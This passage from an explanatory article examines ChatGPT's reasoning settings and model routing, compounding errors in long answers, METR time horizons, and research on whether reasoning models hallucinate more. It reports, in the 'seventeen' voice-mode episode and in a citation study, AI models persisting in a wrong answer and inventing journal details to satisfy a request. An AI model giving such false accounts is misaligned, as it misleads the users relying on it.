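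Most people don't seem to use the higher reasoning settings much. In the August system card, OpenAI says it runs its safety tests at the lowest settings because these cover "the vast majority of usage". It gives no percentage. Many of those questions are surely easy and gain nothing from reasoning, but some must be hard. If users in the invented example raised the setting for only one hard question in ten, the overall error rate would be 6.4%, barely better than with no reasoning.

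The quality of the lowest setting therefore matters more to most users than the number of higher settings. OpenAI made a version of this argument after The Decoder described free users as restricted to a weaker model, replying that GPT-5.6 Luna was a step up from GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free default. The Decoder accepted that but maintained that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's best reasoning models and that many didn't realize it. Both are right, since free users' quick answers have improved but the Think button still only gives Luna more time.

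### The letters in "seventeen"

On September 13, 2026, a content creator known as Husk posted a video of himself asking ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". It answered three, but the correct answer is four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes how ChatGPT spelled the word out correctly several times and still kept answering three.

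In the video, ChatGPT said it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that it was using GPT-Live-1, an older voice model that can pass questions to more powerful ones, and that the model hadn't done so here. OpenAI had announced four days before the video that voice mode could use its newer models for harder questions.

Counting the letters in "seventeen" probably didn't look hard. A child can do it, but it can be surprisingly difficult for language models because they work with tokens, not single letters. A system that delegates only questions that look hard will miss ones like this.

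Husk asked the employee why the model hadn't delegated to a stronger model once he disputed its answer, and the employee called this a "good point". A user's disagreement is useful evidence that a question was harder than it looked. Users are sometimes wrong when they object, but delegating then would only add a few seconds, as long as the stronger model checked the answer instead of just agreeing with the user.

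The video shows that a product's best model may play no part in an answer. One video can't show how often voice mode fails to delegate, and nobody reported whether a stronger model would have got this question right. The video also casts doubt, for voice mode, on Turley's assurance a year earlier that users could find out which model was active by asking. An on-screen label set by the software that runs the model would be more reliable than the model's own reply.

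### Should software or users choose?

The best argument for choosing the model automatically is that most people don't pick one themselves. Many don't know that ChatGPT contains different models, and those who do often can't tell which questions need the stronger one. The refinancing question, for example, seems simple until someone notices that the fee is missing or that the house might be rented out.

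Users know how much depends on the answer, which a router can't determine from the question. The same question about break-even dates might come from a student doing homework or from a homeowner who will sign a contract tomorrow. The homeowner has good reason to wait a minute for more reasoning, even if the chance of an error is small. Users also have no interest in saving OpenAI money, whereas the company that tunes a router pays for every token of reasoning and wants people to return the next day.

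These arguments support letting software choose by default and letting the user overrule it. ChatGPT worked this way for free users until December 2025 and for Plus and Pro subscribers until September 2026. The present design relies on people to recognize when their questions are hard, and the low use of manual reasoning before GPT-5 suggests that they usually won't. The design would be easier to defend if instant mode were nearly as good as reasoning on the questions people ask, or if it regularly suggested more reasoning when an answer looked doubtful.

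DeepSeek let users turn on reasoning with its DeepThink button, while Google's AI Mode did not require them to choose. In August 2025, xAI gave Grok an Auto mode that sent complex questions to its reasoning model, along with an Expert mode that always used it.

Anthropic moved much of the decision into the model when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, going further than it had with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The release introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model determines whether to reason and for how long. The light adaptive reasoning in GPT-5.1 Instant was a step in the same direction. A model that has started on the refinancing question can find that no fee was given, which a router reading only the message might miss. But a model may be just as wrong about its need to think as it is about the answer, as when GPT-Live-1 kept answering "three" even though it had a stronger model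 available.

To compare these designs properly, a company could take a random sample of real messages, answer each with and without reasoning, and have experts mark the answers. That would show how many wrong answers reasoning would have prevented, and how many of those questions the router or the user had left in instant mode. Altman's figures on how many people used reasoning don't measure either number.

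## Do errors add up as an answer takes more steps?

A higher reasoning setting gives a model more steps in which to work out an answer, but each step is also another chance to make a mistake. In the simplest model of this problem, every step is right with probability p, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. An answer with n steps is then entirely right with probability

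p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If each step is right 95% of the time, a 20-step answer is entirely right only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this argument against language models in a 2023 debate at New York University. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model predicts each token from the text before it. In his version, every token has some chance of taking the answer off course, so a long answer almost certainly goes wrong.

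Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same formula and draw a more hopeful conclusion. They turn it around to ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of a fully correct answer falls to a chosen level s:

number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy of each step | Chance that a 20-step answer is entirely right | Steps at which that chance falls to about 50% |
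|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its score on a test of short questions, but it lets the model take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of getting the whole answer right.

### Adding correction

The formula assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose instead that it catches and fixes a share c of its errors before they affect anything else. The error rate that matters is then

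remaining step error = original step error × (1 − c)

If a model makes an error in 5% of its steps, a 20-step answer has a 36% chance of being entirely right. If the model catches and fixes 80% of those errors, the error rate falls to 1% per step and the chance rises to 82%.

Checking can also introduce errors. If the same model turns 1% of its correct steps into wrong ones while checking, about 2% of steps are wrong after checking, and the 82% falls to 67%.

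The share of errors caught probably depends on the kind of error, because redoing a calculation can catch a wrong division but not an invented fee. Yu and colleagues also warn that a model can accept a correction to one step and still give a wrong final answer.

### Where the simple model fails

LeCun's version is hard to reconcile with how reasoning models behave. If each token had a 0.1% chance of introducing an error and the model could never recover from one, a 6,000-token trace would succeed about once in 400 attempts. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero became more accurate as its responses grew longer, and current models often solve hard problems after writing thousands of tokens. Many tokens are harmless variations in wording, and a model can sometimes abandon a wrong approach.

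The argument is more plausible for whole steps, such as looking up a fee or dividing two numbers, but steps differ in difficulty. Suppose an answer takes 20 steps. The model finds the lender's current fee correctly 60% of the time and gets each of the other 19 steps right 99.9% of the time. The whole answer is then right 59% of the time, and making the other 19 steps perfect would raise that only to 60%.

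Mistakes can also cluster in a few answers. For example, a model might understand 95 questions out of 100 and get every step right, but misread the other five and get every step wrong. On average, 95% of its steps would be right, and so would 95% of its answers, however many steps they took. Multiplying the average step accuracy across a 20-step answer would wrongly predict that only 36% of answers were right.

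Some mistakes also don't matter. The earlier comparison of six lenders took 31 tool calls. If each call has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 31 are right is 73%, but a wrong fee for a lender that is much too expensive anyway doesn't change the recommendation.

These complications make it difficult to measure how much harm an early error does. In research that Yu and colleagues review, traces that contained a wrong fact ended in a correct answer less often than other traces. But a hard question can produce both a wrong fact and a wrong answer, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. A better test is to introduce an error deliberately and keep everything else the same.

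### What happens when a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues ran such a test with a task that required no outside knowledge and no planning. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The researchers could make the task as long as they liked without making any step harder.

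The researchers first told the models to answer directly, without reasoning, and gave them one word per turn. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models they tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. The models could look up numbers and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when each task was separate, but they had trouble doing both while keeping track of the total.

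Accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on. This may have been because of the conversation's length or the model's earlier mistakes in it. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history with correct totals or a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. When the history was entirely correct, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while very large ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect. But adding wrong totals to the history made all of these models less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue text in a likely way, since text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

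Self-conditioning can't lower the chance of an error-free answer, because it starts only after the first error. After that, it produces more errors for someone to find and makes recovery less likely.

The effect disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Removing the reasoning from earlier turns, as the software did, may also have helped the model approach each turn afresh. A model without thinking also did better when the researchers showed it only the last few turns, which supports this second explanation. Showing only recent turns wouldn't work in the refinancing conversation if the homeowner had mentioned the move at the beginning.

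The result is encouraging, but it covers one family of models and one simple task. The researchers also scored each new update on its own, even if the earlier total was wrong, so stable accuracy doesn't show that the models corrected old mistakes. Errors may be more persistent in real conversations. In HalluHard, a test of conversations with several turns, models repeated wrong citations from earlier replies.

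Asking a model to check itself was less effective than thinking. Sinha and colleagues told models to recalculate the whole total before each new turn. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available for the conversation, and accuracy fell sharply. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. A user therefore cannot get the 80% catch rate in the earlier example just by adding "check your work" to a question.

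Reasoning also let models do many more steps within a single reply. The researchers looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest models they tried couldn't get past six words. With reasoning, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. Under the constant-error formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, compared with one in about 540 for Gemini. All of these models are from 2025.

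Adding numbers from a list is much more orderly than most work, so success on this task doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. To see whether the same problem occurs in more realistic settings, Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed attempts from three tests of AI agents. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in simulated online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. In one shopping attempt, for example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about whether an earlier mistake led to a later one.

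### When the false statement is part of the question

A model may also pick up a mistake from a web page, another model or the user. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tests this with 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. It pairs each question with one true piece of background and several false ones, none of which gives away the answer. Some false versions contradict a scientific rule, some misreport a condition of the problem, and some introduce an outdated theory. Eighteen models answered each version ten times.

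Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with false background information than with true background information. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, by 16.9 points, from 61.6% to 44.7%.

GPT-5.2's replies averaged only about 45 tokens, or a couple of sentences, so this result is probably weak evidence of how it performs at a high reasoning setting. Longer replies did not reliably protect other models. The largest Qwen3 model wrote about 415 tokens per reply when given false background and still lost 10.8 points. Even that is short for a reasoning model, so it remains unclear here whether long reasoning helps.

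*PHRBENCH* also reports that larger models in several families lost more accuracy, even though they corrected false statements more often. Part of this pattern comes from measuring the loss in percentage points. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest lost 4 points and the largest lost 8, but each lost about 15% of the answers it got right when the background was true. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, the larger models also lost a bigger share, so they do seem more vulnerable.

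A correct final answer didn't always mean that the model had detected the false statement. Some models accepted it and still got the answer right, while others worked around it without mentioning it. Models relatively rarely corrected the statement and then reached the right answer. A simple program could predict fairly well from the prompt alone when a model would do both. This is another reason to doubt that one catch rate applies to all errors, since some falsehoods are evidently much easier to correct than others.

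Together, the two experiments suggest that reasoning may protect a model better from its own earlier mistakes than from a false premise. Someone adding up numbers can ignore an old total and start again from the list, but a homeowner's chatbot has no correct fee to go back to if the wrong one is the only fee in the conversation.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers led by Parshin Shojaee published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the center of a dispute about long reasoning. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make gradually longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room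 for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle didn't prevent the failure.

Sinha and colleagues think the Apple study mistook a failure to carry out a plan for a failure to reason. The models followed a correct plan for many moves before they went wrong. This explanation is plausible because each extra disk in the puzzle roughly doubles the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no errors at 99% per move | Chance of no errors at 99.99% per move |
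|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 90% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle drops from 73% with five disks to almost nothing with ten. A steady rate of small errors can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, which is the more interesting of Apple's findings.

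Critics also objected to the test itself. Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could not have passed them. He also argued that models ran out of space to list every move, and that they did much better when asked for a short program that would produce the moves. Khan and colleagues argued that the study had tested models without the tools they would normally use. Lawsen's first objection invalidates the results on the unsolvable puzzles. His objection about space is weaker for the Tower of Hanoi, since the 1,023 moves for ten disks take perhaps 10,000 tokens, which these models could write.

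Later results show that answers of this length are within reach. GPT-5's 2,176 additions were more than twice the number of moves that ten disks require, though additions are a different kind of step. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues described a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. The system gave the strategy to a small, inexpensive model. It prompted the model separately for each move, discarded replies that looked faulty, and collected votes until one answer was far enough ahead.

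Without correction, that system would have had only about a 35% chance of finishing, even with an error rate of one in a million moves. Voting worked because the model was usually right about each move and its mistakes were mostly scattered. But voting helped little when Sinha and colleagues tried it on their adding task. Computer-checked proofs are stricter than voting because a program checks every step. Neither method would show the homeowner whether a lender's fee was current.

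### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The longest tasks in this debate come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a given chance of success. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, not the time the model spends on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

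To estimate a horizon, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The best models in March 2025 had a 50% horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Small errors haven't stopped models from completing long tasks.

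A 50% chance of success is far too low for most purposes, though, so it is natural to ask what the same model can do more reliably. If failure were equally likely in every hour of human work, the formula from the start of this section would apply with hours in place of steps:

chance of success on a task of t hours = 0.5^(t ÷ 27)

A model with a 27-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 8.7 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes.

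METR's own measurements suggest that reliability falls faster than the constant-failure formula predicts. The formula makes the 80% horizon about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, found it to be roughly 5 times shorter. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The formula predicts 44 minutes at 80%.

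The gap seems to have persisted in 2026. According to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which would imply a 50% horizon of 9.6 hours if the failure rate were constant. When METR added an early version of Mythos to its results in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This suggests that Mythos's estimated 50% horizon was above 16 hours, in which case the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon was again at least 5.

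| Assumption about a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% | Horizon at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| METR's type of curve, with the ratio of 5 from its original paper | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |

The lower row is an extrapolation, especially at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

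The constant-failure formula is wrong partly because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for a model. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on all six attempts at about a third, failed on all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been like a coin toss, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks. So its failures came less from random slips than from particular tasks it couldn't do. Because failures cluster this way, asking the same model to try again would often not help.

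Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, whereas a constant failure rate per minute would make AI much more likely to fail at the longer ones. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

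The horizons are also uncertain. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Only 5 of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more had measured human times. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modeling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low, but the speed of improvement changed by under 10% in every version of the analysis. The November figure of 27 hours comes from newer tasks, so these problems may not affect it equally, but the exact number is still best treated with some caution.

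A chatbot with a 27-hour horizon may still be unreliable on some questions that a person could answer in 20 minutes. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score the results. An agent working on them can often run its code, see an error message and try again. A chatbot answering a question about loan fees may not have that chance to correct itself. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

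A long answer is also not always a long task. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work divides into independent pieces. Comparing six lenders is similar, since a wrong fee for one lender affects only that lender's row of the table. But the model uses the moving date for every lender, so a wrong date could make all six rows wrong.

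## Do reasoning models invent facts more often than other models?

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that seemed to invent facts more often than an older one, o1. The system card, a safety report released with the models, gives results for PersonQA, a set of questions about people that can be answered from public information (OpenAI, 2025). o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions, o4-mini on 48%, and o1 on 16%.

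Dozens of headlines followed about the new models hallucinating more. Willison (2025) wasn't sure that the score justified them, and noted that OpenAI didn't seem to have shared any further details of PersonQA. The result is also weak evidence against reasoning because o1 is a reasoning model too, so the comparison includes no model that answers without reasoning.

Later research suggests that some reasoning models invent facts more often than some other models, but it doesn't show that reasoning is the cause. Turning reasoning on usually helps with questions that only require remembering a fact.

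### More answers, right and wrong

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, which leads to more accurate claims and more false ones. The published figures fit this. The last two columns below are calculated on the assumption that both of OpenAI's rates are shares of all questions.

| Model | Right | Hallucinated | No specific answer | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
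| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

On this reading, o3 answered 92% of the questions and o1 answered 63%. Of the 29 percentage point difference, 12 points were right answers and 17 were wrong ones.

Answering more often explains only part of the gap. If o3 had answered 92% of the questions but gotten the same share of its answers wrong as o1, it would have hallucinated on 23% of all the questions instead of 33%. The other ten percentage points may be due only to o3 attempting the hardest questions, which o1 declined. OpenAI didn't claim to know the cause and called for more research.

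o4-mini is a different case, since it gave fewer right answers than o1 as well as more wrong ones. OpenAI had expected this because smaller models know less about the world.

The gap between o3 and o1 was also much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, where o3 hallucinated on 51% and o1 on 44%. Someone who saw only those results would probably not have concluded that something had gone wrong with o3.

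### Three comparisons that people confuse

Comparing two released models, such as o3 and o1, can show which one is more reliable but not why, because the models may differ in size, training data and willingness to answer.

Comparing a model before and after reasoning training comes closer to showing whether reasoning causes invented facts. But developers rarely change one thing at a time, so a drop in accuracy could come from the new data or the rewards and have little to do with reasoning.

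The cleanest comparison tests the same trained model with reasoning on and off. This is the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to press ChatGPT's Think button. But it can't show whether reasoning training made the model invent facts more often, because the model has had that training in both settings.

### Does reasoning training make models worse at facts?

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 reasoning models with counterparts that answer without reasoning. They tested the models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of general-knowledge questions, and gave them no documents to consult. They grouped the pairs by how the developers had trained the reasoning model.

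| Reasoning training | Pairs | Change in SimpleQA accuracy | Change in TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 4 | All rose, by 0.6 to 4.7 points | All rose, by 2.2 to 4.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | Two fell by 3 to 4 points, one rose by 0.6 | All fell, by 5.6 to 29.9 points |
| Worked examples only | 5 | Four fell by 2 to 5 points, one rose by 0.1 | Three fell, two rose slightly |

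The top row is the most relevant to chatbots because Hu and colleagues call its recipe dominant. DeepSeek-R1, one of the four, answered 28.5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's model without reasoning.

A model can score poorly on accuracy without inventing facts, as some of the worst results in the table show. DeepMath-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning only, sometimes repeated one idea until it ran out of space. When asked for a line of dialogue from *House of the Dragon*, it wrote the same false quotation over and over and never gave an answer. A model grader found this kind of repetition in 15% to 18% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers, but in only about 6% of those from GLM-Z1-32B, which was trained with the full recipe.

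The three rows also don't share a baseline. Yao and colleagues compared most of the models in the top row with versions already trained to follow instructions, but generally compared the others with models that had only been pretrained. One pair in the top row, Qwen3-32B, is a single model with reasoning turned on and off. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they trained none of these models and couldn't control the data or settings. Their results are a good reason not to treat "reasoning models" as a single category, but they don't establish that adding worked examples prevents hallucination.

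*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports the opposite for models trained on long reasoning traces or with large-scale reinforcement learning. These models had much higher hallucination rates on all three of its tests. According to Hu and colleagues, the paper found that reinforcement learning often raised the rate even after training on worked examples, which contradicts the top row of the table.

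Part of the conflict probably comes from what the researchers counted. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* includes a test that counts false judgments as hallucinations, but making a judgment is a different task from recalling a name or a date. In a sample of 200 errors, most came from incorrect reasoning steps. The proposed explanation is that training rewarded the final answer and ignored the steps, as DeepSeek's did. This is plausible, but it explains bad reasoning better than invented facts.

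### Reasoning can help a model remember

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning helps models answer even questions that seem to require no reasoning, like "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, using 2,000 mostly single-fact questions and no web search. The models answered each question many times. Reasoning raised the share of questions they got right on one attempt. It often had an even larger effect on the share they got right at least once, nearly doubling it in some cases.

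Some of the benefit didn't depend on the content of the reasoning. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the model was evidently using the extra tokens for computation that doesn't appear in the text. On the harder set, however, results declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

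Recalling related facts also helped. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong king. With reasoning, it listed the earlier kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from that reasoning, removed the statement that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. It answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

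*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. Among facts that Gemini 3 Pro had stored, thinking improved recall of rare ones by 20.1 percentage points and of popular ones by 11.3. Thinking only helps a model recall facts it has learned. It might help a chatbot remember what refinancing typically costs, but not a fee that a lender set last week.

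The same habit of listing related facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces. On the harder set of questions, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one wrong fact. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Gekhman and colleagues also compared traces for the same question, to allow for differences in difficulty, and those with a wrong fact still tended to do worse. But the researchers did not insert the wrong facts themselves, so a trace may contain one because the model's reasoning had already gone wrong.

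The study also measured right answers, and o3 shows that a model can give more right answers and more false ones at once.

### When the facts are in front of the model

Many chatbot questions don't depend on the model's memory because the user supplies the facts. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *HalluWorld*, using small artificial worlds whose exact state a program tracks. They counted any false claim about such a world as a hallucination.

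In one group of tests, the models read descriptions of rooms containing objects, doors, rivers and fires, then answered questions about them. More reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.5, all questions | Sonnet 4.6, all questions | Sonnet 4.6, causal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| Low | 5.0% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
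| Medium | 5.0% | 7.7% | 24.0% |
| High | 4.8% | 8.0% | 25.9% |
| Maximum | Not tested | 8.1% | 27.1% |

The causal questions ask what will happen next. In one level, water rises a row at a time and the model has to work out which tiles a person will still be able to cross. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the future gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. However, most of the increase in the error rate came with the first small amount of reasoning, whereas one might expect a steady rise with effort if they are right.

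In the other two groups of tests, reasoning helped a lot. On questions about chess positions and games, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 48.3% without reasoning to 0.3% at medium effort. Sonnet 4.6's fell from 39.7% to 19.8%. In the tests that used records of software work, Sonnet's error rate fell from 20.8% without reasoning to 13.8% at maximum effort, and GPT-5.5's fell from 13.6% to 5.9% at medium effort.

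These gains may be somewhat inflated. The standard setup gave models 16,000 tokens for thinking but only 256 for an answer, so a model without reasoning had little room to work through a chess game in its reply.

Unanswerable questions about the software records were an exception. GPT-5.5 wrongly gave a definite answer to 19% of them without reasoning, 23% at medium effort, 16% at high effort and 21% at the highest setting. Users therefore couldn't rely on a higher setting to make the model more cautious on these questions.

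Many of the mistakes in *HalluWorld* are faulty inferences. A model that miscounts the captures in a chess game has all the evidence it needs but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The results are therefore more relevant to the break-even calculation in the refinancing example than to the invented loan fee. They also depend heavily on the choice of test. Someone who saw only the chess results would think that reasoning had nearly eliminated hallucination in GPT-5.5.

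### Questions about things that don't exist

Better recall doesn't help when a model is asked about something that doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests whether models abstain in such cases. Jung and Gonen created more than 60,000 plausible names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only names that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A model grader counted any response other than abstaining as a hallucination.

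The wording of the question mattered a lot. When asked directly whether an invented term existed, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model that anyone can download, failed to abstain only 4% of the time at low effort. When asked what the term meant, it failed to abstain 55% of the time. The model could often tell that a term was fake, but it didn't reliably use that ability when the question assumed the term was real.

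Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but their results are less clear-cut when averaged over four kinds of question about invented terms.

| Model | Type | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No reasoning training | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No reasoning training | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | Reasoning | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | No reasoning training | 40% |
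| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Reasoning | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | No reasoning training | 69% |

Both reasoning models did badly, but the worst model in the study had no reasoning training. The models also differ in size and developer, and two reasoning models are too few to support a general rule. Jung and Gonen do cite a similar result from another test, AbstentionBench, in which reasoning training made models worse at declining to answer.

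GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less when it reasoned more, the opposite of what the general conclusion would suggest. However, the results include only replies that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of space before reaching one. If the unfinished replies would have ended in invented answers, the real improvement was smaller.

The models that abstained most often on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low score in the table doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at telling real names from invented ones.

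Newer models still hallucinate. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did so on 42% of questions about what an invented term meant. Jung and Gonen observed that web search often helps chatbots decline to answer, because a search for something that doesn't exist usually finds nothing. Rare terms are harder, since a search may turn up a few vaguely related pages.

### When the true answer doesn't fit the request

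A model may also know many relevant facts, but none that quite fit the user's request. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, created this situation by asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Researchers in these areas publish much of their best-known work at conferences instead of in journals. The models had no outside tools and had to fill in every field of every citation without adding any explanation, so they couldn't say that they knew fewer than ten suitable articles.

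Twenty students looked up the resulting citations. The bottom row below comes from subtracting the other three from 100%.

| What the citation was | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real paper, openly listed as a conference paper or preprint | 75% | 13% | 66% | 26% |
| A real paper, falsely listed as a journal article | 5% | 11% | 7% | 13% |
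| An invented paper | 8% | 11% | 6% | 12% |
| A real journal article | 12% | 65% | 21% | 49% |

In one false listing, a model assigned a well-known NeurIPS conference paper to an IEEE journal, with a made-up volume number and page range. Niimi calls this distortion and argues that reasoning models follow the instruction even when that means giving false information.

The table supports part of that argument. False listings roughly doubled in both models, and invented papers also became more common. GPT-5.2's increase in invented papers, from 20 to 27 out of 250, is small enough to be chance. But real journal articles replaced most of the disobedient answers that disappeared. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 supplied about five times as many of the articles the user wanted.

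Whether this is an improvement depends on how carefully the user checks. Users can easily notice and discard a conference paper that is listed as one, but a real title with a false journal is harder to catch because a quick search will find the title.

The number of accurate citations (real papers with correct details, whether or not they came from journals) rose from 140 to 166 out of 250 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini. Niimi recommends letting models decline, for example by answering "I don't know". The experiment forbade that, so it can't show how often reasoning models would distort a citation if they were free to leave it out.

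### Why 58 sources didn't settle the question

If reasoning itself makes models less reliable about facts, an experiment should be able to show it. Yu and colleagues define a test for this. It takes a single change, such as turning reasoning on, and compares results with and without it. The change must improve reasoning and reduce factual reliability at the same time:

gain in reasoning score > smallest gain that matters

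loss in factual reliability > smallest loss that matters

Researchers have to choose both thresholds in advance. Suppose they decide that a 5-point gain in reasoning and a 2-point loss in factual reliability are enough to matter. Turning on reasoning then raises a model's score on logic problems from 60% to 75%, and lowers its share of factual questions free of false answers from 80% to 76%. The 15-point gain and the 4-point loss both exceed the thresholds, but the result must also be precise enough to rule out chance. If the true loss could plausibly be as small as 1 point, the experiment wouldn't have established the effect.

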